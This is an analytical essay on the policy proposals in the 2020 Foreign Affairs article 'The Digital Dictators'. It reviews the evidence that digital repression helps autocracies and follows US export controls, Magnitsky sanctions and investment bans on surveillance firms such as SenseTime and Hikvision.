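# Policy proposals in "The Digital Dictators": how Joseph Wright and his coauthors would counter AI-enabled repression

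## The 2020 article, its evidence and its list of proposals

Digital repression is a government's use of the internet, social media and artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor, censor or punish its citizens and keep political control. It ranges from crude measures, such as cutting off a country's internet during protests, to camera networks that recognise faces. Digital authoritarianism, a broader term used in policy debates, covers both autocratic rule that relies on such methods and the spread of those methods abroad. *The Digital Dictators*, a February 2020 article in Foreign Affairs by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, explains how these methods help dictators stay in power and what the United States should do about it.

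Wright is a professor at Pennsylvania State University and, according to his profile there, studies the conditions under which dictatorships rise and fall. He, Barbara Geddes and Frantz built the Autocratic Regimes data set, which they introduced in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). It covers 280 autocratic regimes and records when each began and ended, and what replaced it. Frantz taught at Michigan State University. Kendall-Taylor directed the Transatlantic Security Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Wright, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor all signed the proposals, and nothing identifies any of them as Wright's alone.

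### The argument

"The Digital Dictators" begins with how dictatorships fall. Coups brought down about a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests about 16 percent. Of the 44 that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups brought down around 9 percent and protests 23 percent, or ten regimes. Elections removed 19, more than either, but many of those elections followed mass protest campaigns, and the article concludes that protest is now the greatest danger a dictator faces. Social media had made crowds easier to gather, as the fall of long-serving rulers in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen in the early 2010s seemed to confirm.

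Dictators then learned to use the same technology against protesters. The article's main example is Cambodia, where thousands demonstrated against Prime Minister Hun Sen after a fraudulent election in July 2013. An internet provider blocked Facebook for a time, and the authorities in one province closed more than 40 internet cafés. The government set up a Cyber War Team to look for hostile posts and gave itself broad control over telecommunications firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The article attributes only part of this decline to the digital measures, and because Hun Sen's government also used brute force, the case cannot show how large that part was.

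"The Digital Dictators" attributes the spread of these methods to their low price. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 employees and at least half a million informants in a country of about 16 million; by one count there was a spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could copy that. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one agent or informant for every 5,090 people, and Chad under Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000. A government today can buy the equipment and train a small staff to run it, often with Chinese help. Over a dozen authoritarian regimes had surveillance technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Israeli and Italian firms had sold surveillance software to Uganda, and American firms had exported facial recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These purchases matter most for the proposals, because another government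 may be able to regulate the sellers.

### What the working paper measured

The statistics behind these claims appeared a month later in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020), a working paper for the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem). V-Dem asks specialists on each country to score its political life year by year. The paper's index of digital repression combines their answers to six questions, which cover the following points.

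| Item | What the experts judged | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Social media censorship | How far the government deletes or filters political posts | 0.908 |
| Social media monitoring | How comprehensively it watches political content | 0.910 |
| Social media shutdowns | How often it blocks whole platforms | 0.855 |
| Internet shutdowns | How often it cuts domestic access | 0.919 |
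| Internet filtering | How often it blocks political websites | 0.898 |
| State-run alternatives | How widely people use platforms the government controls | 0.806 |

The authors checked that the six items belong together using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently items vary together. For *k* standardised items with an average correlation *r* between pairs, alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Their value of 0.943 for six items implies an average correlation of about 0.73, so experts who score a country high on one item tend to score it high on the rest. Dictatorships average 0.79 on the resulting scale and democracies −0.51, with North Korea scoring highest.

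The index matches records from outside V-Dem poorly. It correlates at only 0.20 and 0.25 with two independent counts of internet shutdowns, and at 0.17 with the OpenNet Initiative's scores for political filtering. The outside sources also match one another poorly. Frantz and her coauthors suggest that the counts include local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, whereas V-Dem's experts judge what happens nationally.

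A larger problem is that the index omits the proposals' main targets, biometric hardware and the firms that sell surveillance abroad. None of its six items covers biometric identification (recognising a person by face, voice, gait or another bodily trait) or records whether a government made or imported its equipment. The closest item, on monitoring, covers only social media. The working paper can therefore support the general claim that digital repression works, but it does not directly test the effects of cameras or of the trade in them.

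### Protest, violence and survival

In their analysis of protest, the authors compared each dictatorship with itself over time, from 2001 to 2017, so that lasting differences between countries such as China and Chad could not affect the result. They also compared each year's protests with the previous year's index, because experts who score a year already know how it ended. Tunisia's scores, for example, dropped sharply for 2011, after protesters had toppled the regime, so a same-year comparison would have mistaken an effect of the protests for their cause.

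A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowers the chance of at least one protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The base is 58 percent, so the chance drops to roughly 53. (In Foreign Affairs the authors wrote that 60 percent of all dictatorships faced a protest between 2000 and 2017. That looks like a slip, because the working paper's appendix gives 58 percent as the share of years with a protest and 94 percent as the share of regimes that ever faced one. The correct figure suits their argument better.)

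The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The estimate of 4 to 6 points comes from a flexible machine-learning estimator; a linear model with separate terms for every regime and every year gives about 35 points, and a simpler linear model without the regime terms gives about 13. The direction of the effect hardly varies, but in the model with regime and year terms, the effect is no longer statistically significant once the authors control for trade or for the independence of the courts.

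Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship's digital repression rose from one year to the next, torture and political killings tended to rise as well. Earlier changes in digital repression helped predict later changes in violence, but not the reverse. This fits the expectation that digital repression assists violence by helping the police identify whom to arrest. It was also plausible that digital repression would replace violence, because a regime that prevents protest has less need to crush it. They cite Egypt, where the government reportedly broke into dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures. V-Dem's experts score both kinds of repression, so their impression of a bad year could affect both scores. When Frantz and colleagues repeated the test with measures drawn from Amnesty International and US State Department reports, the link remained positive, though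 its size varied widely.

The findings on survival are much weaker. When dictatorships are compared with one another (the "pooled" model), a one-unit difference in the index goes with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, or about a third of the 3.7 percent base rate. But regimes that censor heavily differ from others in many ways, and the survivors also had greater technical capacity. When the authors followed each regime over time instead, the effect shrank to about 0.4 of a point, with a standard error just as large. The pooled result is not statistically significant under two more conventional methods, and the authors acknowledge in the appendix that the estimates give "little support" to the idea that digital repression prevents collapse. With only 35 collapses to study, a real effect could easily go undetected.

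"The Digital Dictators", which the same authors published in Foreign Affairs, leaves out this caution. It says that digital autocracies had grown "far more durable" than both their predecessors and their less technically able peers, and that new technology had "indisputably strengthened the grip of authoritarian regimes". It reports that of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. This repeats the pooled comparison without its controls. The article also reports that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and nearly 25 since. But a regime that had ruled for 25 years by 2017 took power in 1992 or earlier, before these tools had spread, so something else must account for a good part of its long life. The evidence on protest justifies concern about digital repression,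 but the claim about durability goes further than the authors' own tests support.

### Later evidence on surveillance AI

Some later research on facial recognition supports the article on a point its index could not measure. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched purchases of facial recognition by Chinese police authorities with records of local unrest, and found that purchases rose in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Because police buy most where they expect trouble, simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would not show whether it worked. The economists instead used weather conditions that make unrest more likely. Those conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already built up a stock of facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference. Beraja and his coauthors conclude that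 the technology supplies part of the state's power to coerce, not that China owes its stability chiefly to AI.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the same group, examines 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, relative to their imports of other advanced technology, and more likely to get it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American exports showed no such political pattern. Purchases from China also coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' institutions, though this does not establish that the purchases caused the decline. Strong democracies also imported the technology, averaging 18 deals each, compared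 with between eight and nine for other countries.

Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) make a broader case for the diagnosis in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They find that advances in AI and communication technology held back democracy in many countries over the past decade. They assume that citizens and rulers can both use the technology, but that rulers gain more because they are more likely to have large administrative records to feed into it. They then prove that technical progress tightens rulers' control over civil society in autocracies and in fragile democracies, where elections are competitive but courts, the press and watchdogs are too weak to check the government reliably. The proof depends on that assumption, and because the study treats AI together with older communication technology, its results don't separate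 the effect of cameras from that of ordinary censorship.

Sceptics doubt that the data are as useful to rulers as this supposes. Eddie Yang of Purdue University, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that people under repression hide what they think, which leaves an AI system less information to learn from. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that when threats are rare, even an accurate system mostly flags people who pose none. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1 percent of everyone else, nearly 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. Police who chase every alert waste effort and make enemies, but raising the threshold for an alert means missing some opponents. Better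 software can reduce the errors but not remove this trade-off. In Iran, cameras that detected women without the compulsory headscarf did not stop the mass uprising of January 2026, which the regime put down with live ammunition. In the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, Lian noted that surveillance still needs people to enforce it, and that they can shirk or disobey.

Evidence from China gives the sceptics some support. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the China Dissent Monitor, which recorded rising incidents of public dissent even as digital control deepened. This does not contradict the study of Chinese police purchases, because protest can grow nationally but grow less where the police have facial recognition. Carrozza and her coauthors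 also accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. They see more danger in semi-democratic countries, which can now buy ready-made systems they could never have built.

The statistical argument about false alarms is also weaker against the proposals than it first appears, because it applies to searches of an entire population for unknown dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI can identify a person the police already suspect and have a picture of, which is the ordinary use of the biometric equipment that Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright wanted to keep from dictators.

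### The proposals

The proposals take up only the last few paragraphs of the article and are addressed almost entirely to the United States. The first three come from a December 2019 CNAS report.

- Congress should restrict exports of hardware that contains AI-enabled biometric identification, such as face, voice and gait recognition.
- It should impose further sanctions on businesses and other bodies that supply surveillance technology, training or equipment to authoritarian regimes implicated in human rights abuses.
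- It should consider a law to stop Americans investing in companies that build AI tools for repression. The authors name SenseTime, a Chinese AI company.
- The government should use the Global Magnitsky Act, a 2016 law that allows sanctions on foreigners involved in serious human rights abuse or corruption, against individuals who commit or assist abuses with AI. Chinese officials responsible for atrocities in Xinjiang, where the state has detained more than a million Uyghurs, are "clear candidates".
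- US agencies and civil society groups should help fragile democracies in particular to strengthen the laws that govern surveillance, and should train local watchdogs to check abuse.
- The United States should lead in AI and set an example in its own use of it.
- With like-minded democracies, it should develop a standard for digital surveillance that balances security against privacy and human rights.
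- It should work with allies to set and enforce international rules, and regain its leadership in multilateral institutions such as the United Nations.

The proposals vary in how specific and firm they are. The export limits name a class of goods, and the Magnitsky proposal names a law and a set of targets. But Congress is asked only to "consider" the investment ban, and the surveillance standard is described only by the balance it should strike. "The Digital Dictators" nonetheless calls American leadership in AI and its norms perhaps the most critical part of the response. It acknowledges that much of this technology is dual use, since a camera network that helps the police find a thief can also help them find a dissident, but it gives little guidance on this problem. It recommends better laws and stronger watchdogs for fragile democracies, and restrictions on supply to authoritarian buyers.

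The list does not include circumvention tools, software such as virtual private networks that lets people reach blocked websites and services. This is surprising because four of the six items in the authors' index concern censoring, filtering or shutting down what people can see online. Circumvention tools can get around at least the filtering, although they do not work when a government has cut the connection altogether.

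## Export controls on biometric surveillance technology

The first proposal in "The Digital Dictators", which takes up half a sentence, is that Congress restrict exports of hardware that incorporates AI-enabled face, voice or gait recognition. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can go to certain countries or users. CNAS published two reports that dealt with surveillance exports in December 2019, and the proposal's wording comes from its *The American AI Century* (2019), a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI.

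CNAS wanted Congress to extend Title IX of Public Law 101-246 to hardware with AI-enabled biometric identification. Title IX, which Congress passed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, restricts licences for exports of crime-control and crime-detection equipment to China. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues dropped both the reference to the statute and the limit to China. The change matters because their article also cites American sales of facial recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which an amendment to a law on China would not have covered. They did not say which countries a broader restriction should cover.

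*The American AI Century* based its case for these controls more on American conduct than on Chinese capability. American companies and universities had already contributed to abuses in Xinjiang through research partnerships, exports and investments, sometimes without knowing it, and several had pulled out of deals. In September 2019 the State Department circulated draft guidance for exporters of surveillance equipment, which CNAS thought sensible but too weak because it was voluntary. The report also recommends controls meant to hold China back, but these apply to chipmaking equipment, a market in which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had a 90 percent share. It does not claim a comparable share for cameras. CNAS also doubted that export controls suited AI software, which may be why the proposal covers only hardware, even though facial recognition is done by software.

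The other report, *Rising to the China Challenge* (Ratner, Kliman and colleagues, 2019), called on the Commerce Department, rather than Congress, to write a rule based on how a Chinese buyer would use a product. The rule would cover important American products, and foreign ones developed by US companies and their subsidiaries, if the buyer meant to use them for surveillance, cyberespionage, domestic security or human rights abuses. Within one month, the same think tank had proposed both a list-based control, which depends on what the product is, and an end-use control, which depends on what it will be used for. Much of the later argument was over which of the two suits surveillance technology.

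### How an export licence works

Water cannon are the simplest example of how export controls work. In November 2019 Congress directed the president to stop licensing exports of water cannon and other riot equipment to the Hong Kong police. But water cannon did not need a licence for Hong Kong at the time, so there was no licence to refuse. In October 2020 the Commerce Department's *Controls on Exports and Reexports of Water Cannon Systems* (2020) introduced a licence requirement.

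The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first defined water cannon and added them to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology that need an export licence for at least some destinations. Each entry gives a reason for control. Some reasons, such as nuclear proliferation, rest on agreements with other countries. Others are America's own, including "crime control", which covers water cannon. Exporters then look up the destination in a country chart. Under crime control, they need a licence to send water cannon and similar goods to most countries outside NATO and certain other military allies.

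The exporter must also check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled goods only under licence. If the sale needs a licence, officials at BIS and other agencies decide whether to approve the exporter's application. They consider applications for crime-control goods case by case and generally approve them unless there is civil disorder at the destination or a risk that the goods will be used for human rights abuses.

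A water cannon has few uses apart from moving crowds, but the parts of a system that helps a city's police find wanted people in a crowd can also be used for other purposes. The Commerce Department (2024), in *Crime Controls and Expansion/Update of U.S. Persons Controls*, divides such a system into cameras, data storage, processing computers and the software that models faces. The cameras could also watch a car park. The computers are ordinary servers, and their graphics chips could also process medical scans. The software is the most distinctive part, but a similar algorithm can unlock a phone, by comparing one face with one stored picture, or search a crowd, by comparing thousands of faces with a police database.

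This makes the phrase "hardware that incorporates" biometric identification hard to apply. A law that covers only complete systems would let a seller ship cameras and servers without the recognition software and leave a local contractor to install it. Covering the parts would also restrict equipment for car parks and hospitals. Cloud services are another problem, because the police can send pictures to a company's servers and get names back without importing any equipment.

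Harmless uses of the technology can also contribute to harmful ones. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), writing for the Brookings Institution, point out that companies can use data from identity checks at banks and gyms to make their facial recognition more accurate, and that a police state can later use the improved technology. Officials licensing the export of a gym's door scanner could not take account of that later use.

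### The debate over lists and uses

In July 2020, five months after "The Digital Dictators" appeared, BIS asked the public whether it should require licences for facial recognition software and other biometric surveillance systems. It received 22 comments, half of which supported controls on end uses and end users over new entries on the list, the Commerce Department later reported. Exporters argued that the technology was widespread, that any definition would soon be out of date, and that a list broad enough to prevent abuse would also hamper innovation. Carmakers, for instance, were developing facial recognition for keyless entry. Other commenters warned that governments were using the technology to follow people's movements and link their actions to profiles containing fingerprints, iris scans and DNA.

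The exporters had an obvious interest in the outcome, since a rule based on use leaves most sales unrestricted, but their point about definitions is sound. End-use controls are weak, however, because the seller must find out what the buyer intends, and the buyer can lie about it.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, also favoured controls on use. In its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), it judged that controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because they were so widely available. It proposed instead that firms selling the most powerful AI chips to China certify that the buyer would not use them for designated human rights abuses. Firms would also report every sale to BIS each quarter, with the quantity and the customer. The commission expected this to delay trade less than a list-based control. It acknowledged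 that such controls would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology, but thought they might deter American firms from knowingly helping with abuse.

The commission's plan has one clear advantage over the proposal in "The Digital Dictators". Few companies make chips of this kind, and BIS can define them by performance, whereas many companies make cameras. However, much facial recognition does not require such powerful chips, and a certificate given at the time of sale does not bind later buyers.

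The commission also doubted that the Commerce Department could manage the controls. A 2018 law required the department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls, but by March 2021 it had not named any. Its panel of outside experts on emerging technology did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. The same officials would have had to write and update the definitions in a rule on biometric hardware.

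### What governments did

The State Department completed its guidance in September 2020. It advises companies to look into a foreign government's record, and how it is likely to use a surveillance product, before selling it the product. The guidance remained voluntary, so it did not resolve CNAS's objection to the draft.

A week later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it judged licence applications. Until then it had looked for evidence that the importing government might have violated human rights. Under the new rule it looks for a risk that the goods will be used in abuses, including surveillance and censorship, and it can consider abuses by private bodies as well as governments. The rule also extended this test to nearly all goods that need a licence for some other reason, such as certain sensors and telecommunications equipment. The test applies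 only to exports that already need a licence, so the rule did not affect cameras that could be exported without one. On the same day BIS added water cannon to the control list, but it did not add facial recognition.

Allied governments made a looser commitment. In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, and in March 2023 a larger group endorsed a voluntary code of conduct. Governments that subscribe to the code agree to consider human rights when they license exports of technology that could be used for repression, but each country still decides what to license under its own law. This limits the code because, as the commission noted in its *Blueprint for Action*, many allies had no legal power to impose controls on their own. They relied on bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that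 coordinates controls on dual-use goods. It works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new control.

In December 2022, Congress gave the Commerce Department power to regulate what Americans do for foreign military, security and intelligence services, even when they export nothing. This was not what the article had asked for, but in July 2024 the department used the power to propose a three-part rule, the measure that comes closest to the article's 2020 proposal.

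- Facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance or crowd scanning would go on the control list, along with their software and technology. They would need a licence for the same broad range of countries as water cannon.
- Any item on the control list, whether or not it had to do with surveillance, would need a licence if the exporter knew that it was going to a "foreign-security end user" in a country under a US arms embargo or a comparable restriction. The term covers police and other bodies with power to arrest, detain, monitor or search people, and also prisons, labour camps and private contractors that do such work for them.
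- Americans would need a licence to support those foreign-security bodies that the department had specifically marked on the Entity List, even if no controlled goods were involved.

The department thus combined the two approaches. Its list entry leaves out voice and gait, which the article's proposal covers, but adds software. It exempts systems that only control access to a phone, a car or a building. This exemption protects the carmakers, but it has to depend on what a system is designed for, and the department concedes that there is no longer any effective difference between systems that need the subject's permission and systems that can work in secret.

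The second part would apply based on who the buyer is, so it does not need to define facial recognition. It would cover police forces in China but not those in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which are under no US arms embargo. Controls on sales like those in "The Digital Dictators" would therefore depend entirely on the list entry. The rule does not cover ambulance and fire services, and for other sales officials would presume denial only where they saw an unacceptable risk of abuse. The department expected fewer than 200 additional licence applications, a small number for a rule that covers the police of so many countries.

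Comments closed in September 2024, and what became of the proposal is unclear. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that the department withdrew a rulemaking that would have added and removed crime-control items. This could be the 2024 proposal, but the description is at least as good a fit for the wider revision on which BIS consulted in 2020. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, describes 2025 and the first half of 2026 as a period of stricter enforcement, in which the government increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy. So if the department has dropped the facial recognition proposal, the reason is not a general reluctance to use such controls.

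### Who supplies the technology

In a 2025 investigation, the Associated Press reported that American firms had helped to design and build much of the surveillance system used by the Chinese police, including in Xinjiang. Their products ranged from servers and chips to software for analysing police data. Peterson and Hoffman had also found that US companies were particularly important suppliers of the underlying hardware.

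This evidence supports the diagnosis more strongly than the remedy. A ban on hardware with built-in face, voice or gait recognition would have stopped some of these sales, but not those of general-purpose servers or database programs, which contain no biometric identification. Stopping those would have required a rule based on the buyer, such as the second part of the 2024 proposal or the rule Ratner and colleagues recommended in the same month the article's source appeared.

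American firms matter less outside China. The United States accounts for about 13 percent of the deals that Beraja and his coauthors collected and China for 15 percent, so more than 70 percent involved sellers from other countries. Peterson and Hoffman name Israel, Russia, Japan, South Korea and several European countries among these suppliers. The figures count deals, not their value, and do not show whose chips were in the equipment. US rules can also cover the re-export of American goods from other countries, so US controls could probably affect more of the trade than the 13 percent figure suggests. Even so, if the United States alone restricted exports of finished systems, most of this trade would be unaffected.

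### Would buyers simply turn to China?

The main objection to the proposal is that governments that cannot buy American equipment will buy Chinese equipment instead. Beraja and his coauthors found that 44 percent of China's facial recognition deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, so the buyers who worry Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright already have another supplier. Kendall-Taylor later contributed to a report, CNAS (2021), that predicted illiberal governments would seek out Chinese technology to control protests. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), also from CNAS, warned that the United States had designed its controls for a time when it overwhelmingly dominated technology, and that they were starting to become less useful.

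It is unknown how often buyers would switch sellers. The deals show that other sellers exist, but not what a particular police force would have done if an American firm had turned it down. A substitute might cost more, arrive later or work less well, and any of these would be of some benefit to the people under surveillance. The effect is likely to be small for cameras and ordinary recognition software, since so many countries sell them. It could be larger for the most advanced chips, which few companies can make. The economists' own answer is worldwide regulation of the trade, which Beraja, Kao and their two coauthors argued for in 2023, as reported in Biometric Update's *Scholars propose unified global regulations on facial recognition*.

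Supporters of controls can also reply that American firms should not take part in repression, whatever others sell. The objection overlooks that Kendall-Taylor and colleagues gave a similar reason for their first three measures, which they introduced as a way to ensure that US entities were "not enabling human rights abuses". The Commerce Department likewise gives "distance the United States from such violations" as one purpose of its crime-control licences. The reply is a good one, but it judges a control by whether it ends American involvement, and a control could keep every American company out of Xinjiang without making anyone there freer. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues' finding that digital repression reduces protest then has little bearing on whether to adopt the control, because it matters only if the control makes repression harder.

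In *Democracy by Design*, a CNAS report of December 2020, Frederick (2020) concedes that export restrictions may benefit less scrupulous competitors and push authoritarian governments to develop their own technology, with weaker privacy protections for users. Kara Frederick, who had earlier worked on counterterrorism at Facebook, still recommends making the State Department's guidance legally binding and having the Commerce Department expand controls based on end use, along the lines of *Rising to the China Challenge*. She also proposes giving companies more help in judging their customers, through official country reports that cover each government's digital practices, and setting up university boards to review research partnerships for human rights risks.

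Frederick argues that a company in an authoritarian country may be doing nothing wrong today, but the state can force it to cooperate tomorrow, and it will have no independent court to turn to. That raises a problem for this plan, because the same applies to a buyer who promises an American exporter that a system will only guard an airport. The promise may be honest, but a licence based on end use gives the exporter no way to keep the police from taking over the system later. Frederick does not expect controls to be enough by themselves. She also wants the United States to sell products that can compete with those built under authoritarian governments, and to begin with a federal privacy law at home, including strict limits on the collection and use of facial recognition data.

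## Sanctions and investment bans on surveillance firms and officials

Export controls mostly restrict products, but "The Digital Dictators" also proposes restricting particular companies and people through sanctions on suppliers, a possible investment ban and the Global Magnitsky Act. By the end of 2021, the US government had penalised both targets Kendall-Taylor and colleagues had named, the facial recognition firm SenseTime and the officials responsible for Xinjiang, although it first acted against SenseTime four months before the article was published.

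### What each measure blocks

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Unlicensed supply of American goods, software and technology to the target | The target's own sales, and investment in it |
| Investment ban of 2021 | Americans' trade in the target's listed shares | Trade in goods, and private investment |
| Global Magnitsky sanctions | The target's US assets and nearly all its dealings with Americans | Dealings abroad that involve no Americans and do not pass through the United States |

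A Chinese camera maker on the Entity List can still equip a foreign police force if it buys its parts elsewhere. Global Magnitsky sanctions are far harsher, and also cover any company at least half owned by the target and payments that merely pass through the United States.

"The Digital Dictators" calls for "sanctions" on suppliers without choosing among these measures, which differ greatly in severity. By 2022, for example, the Chinese camera maker Hikvision could not import American goods without a licence, receive American investment or sell to US federal agencies. The US government was then considering Global Magnitsky sanctions on the company, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, argued that the existing restrictions were slight by comparison.

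### Suppliers or whole regimes

Polyakova and Meserole (2019) proposed a broader scheme in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, a Brookings Institution paper published that August. They recommended that the United States designate as "digital authoritarian" any regime that routinely and purposefully used mass surveillance without adequate safeguards. Companies that supplied such a regime, including those in the United States, Europe and Israel, would face heavy sanctions. The paper's summary also calls for sanctions on the regimes themselves, though its detailed recommendations penalise only the suppliers. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright proposed no penalty for client governments as such.

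The two tests would cover different sales. Polyakova and Meserole report that Ecuador's government sent its intelligence services footage from 4,300 cameras in a Chinese-built system. Ecuador holds competitive elections, so a rule about authoritarian regimes would not cover its suppliers, but a rule about surveillance without safeguards could. With a published list of designated governments, companies would also know in advance which customers to avoid. But Washington would have to name friendly governments, such as Saudi Arabia's, or leave them out and make the list look selective. Polyakova and Meserole do not address this problem.

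A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, questions the emphasis on sellers, arguing that demand for surveillance technology and the way governments use it depend more on local politics than on Chinese strategy. If that is right, sanctions on suppliers can make repression more expensive but will not make rulers want it less. Sanctioning the regime itself would at least put some pressure on the buyer.

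### The penalties over Xinjiang

On 9 October 2019 the Commerce Department placed 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional Public Security Bureau and a police college. The other eight were companies, including SenseTime and the large camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), an organisation can be listed when specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it is, or may become, involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote, but they must agree unanimously to remove one.

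The rule required a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, and officials would by default deny licences for nearly all of them. The few exceptions included medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations* that this was apparently the first time the bureau had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve American-controlled goods. The department could therefore penalise a supplier without first tracing an American part to a camp or a police station.

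The United States imposed Global Magnitsky sanctions on 9 July 2020, five months after the article. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights* names the Public Security Bureau and four current or former officials: Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party secretary of Xinjiang; Zhu Hailun, who had set the procedures for running the detention camps; and Huo Liujun and Wang Mingshan, who had led the regional police.

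These sanctions closely match the article's proposal, because the Treasury cited the police force's use of AI. Under Huo and Wang, the force had deployed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which created biometric records for millions of Uyghurs. It tracks where people go, whom they meet and what they read, and flags some as possible threats. The police have reportedly sent some of those flagged to camps without charge or trial.

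The Treasury sanctioned Zhu for being responsible for abuse or complicit in it, and Chen for leading a body whose members had committed abuse during his tenure. The second legal ground makes it easier to sanction senior officials, because the Treasury does not have to show that a party secretary ordered any particular detention.

On 31 July the Treasury also sanctioned the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that also promotes the region's economic development, and two of its officials. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights* (2020), companies had until 30 September to wind down certain dealings with the Corps's subsidiaries. A grace period would be needed only if companies had such dealings, so the sanctions on the Corps probably had more economic effect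 than those on individual officials, who may have owned nothing in the United States.

### SenseTime and the investment ban

In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from investing in certain companies linked to the Chinese military. President Biden extended the ban to surveillance technology on 3 June 2021. *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies* (Biden 2021) declared that Chinese surveillance technology threatened the United States when it was used outside China, or anywhere for repression or serious human rights abuse. The order forbids Americans to buy or sell publicly traded shares of designated companies, or funds designed to give exposure to them. Hikvision was among the first companies it covered. For companies added later, the ban begins after 60 days, and existing shareholders have a year to sell.

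The order did roughly what the article had proposed, but the president issued it under emergency powers, whereas the article had suggested a law. A later president can therefore revoke the ban without Congress.

The Treasury added SenseTime on 10 December 2021. The legal ground, that SenseTime owned a company in China's surveillance technology sector, requires no proof of abuse. The Treasury nonetheless gave some evidence in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, which describes facial recognition programs, developed by a SenseTime subsidiary, that could determine a person's ethnicity. In patent applications, the subsidiary had advertised its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. In its *Company Statement*, SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and said it had been caught up in geopolitical tension.

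SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong for the first time. South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses* put the planned sale at US$768 million, and WorldECR's *Human Rights Day sanctions see Dhaka irked and SenseTime IPO stalled* (2021) reported its postponement. SenseTime listed soon afterwards, on 30 December, with American investors excluded, and raised about US$740 million. Polyakova and Meserole report that SenseTime and two other Chinese facial recognition firms, Yitu and Megvii, also received over US$2 billion in investment initiated by the Chinese government in 2018.

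On 16 December the Treasury extended the ban to eight more companies, including Yitu and Megvii. Some of the Treasury's reasons concerned sales abroad, the main subject of the article's proposal on suppliers. *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* describes a 2018 agreement between CloudWalk and the government of Zimbabwe for a mass surveillance network. Zimbabwe was to send the images to China so that CloudWalk could improve its software's recognition of people with different skin tones. Megvii had exported facial recognition software to Thailand and Pakistan. The ban only stopped Americans from trading the companies' shares, so it did not prevent CloudWalk from carrying out its contract or Megvii from signing new ones.

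### Private investment and the law of 2025

The 2021 order left a gap because young AI companies usually raise money privately, before they have any listed shares. SenseTime could have taken American venture capital while on the list. The Treasury largely closed this gap with an outbound investment restriction, which blocks or screens investment by a country's own citizens and firms in certain foreign companies. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technology in China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

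The rule bars Americans from investing in a Chinese company developing an AI system that is designed exclusively for government intelligence or mass surveillance, or that the company intends for such a use. If surveillance is only one of the uses the system is designed for, and the company does not intend that use, the investor generally only has to notify the Treasury. Most facial recognition has several uses, so whether an investment is banned often depends on what the investor can learn about the company's intentions. The rule generally exempts publicly traded shares, but the 2021 order still applies to shares of companies on its list.

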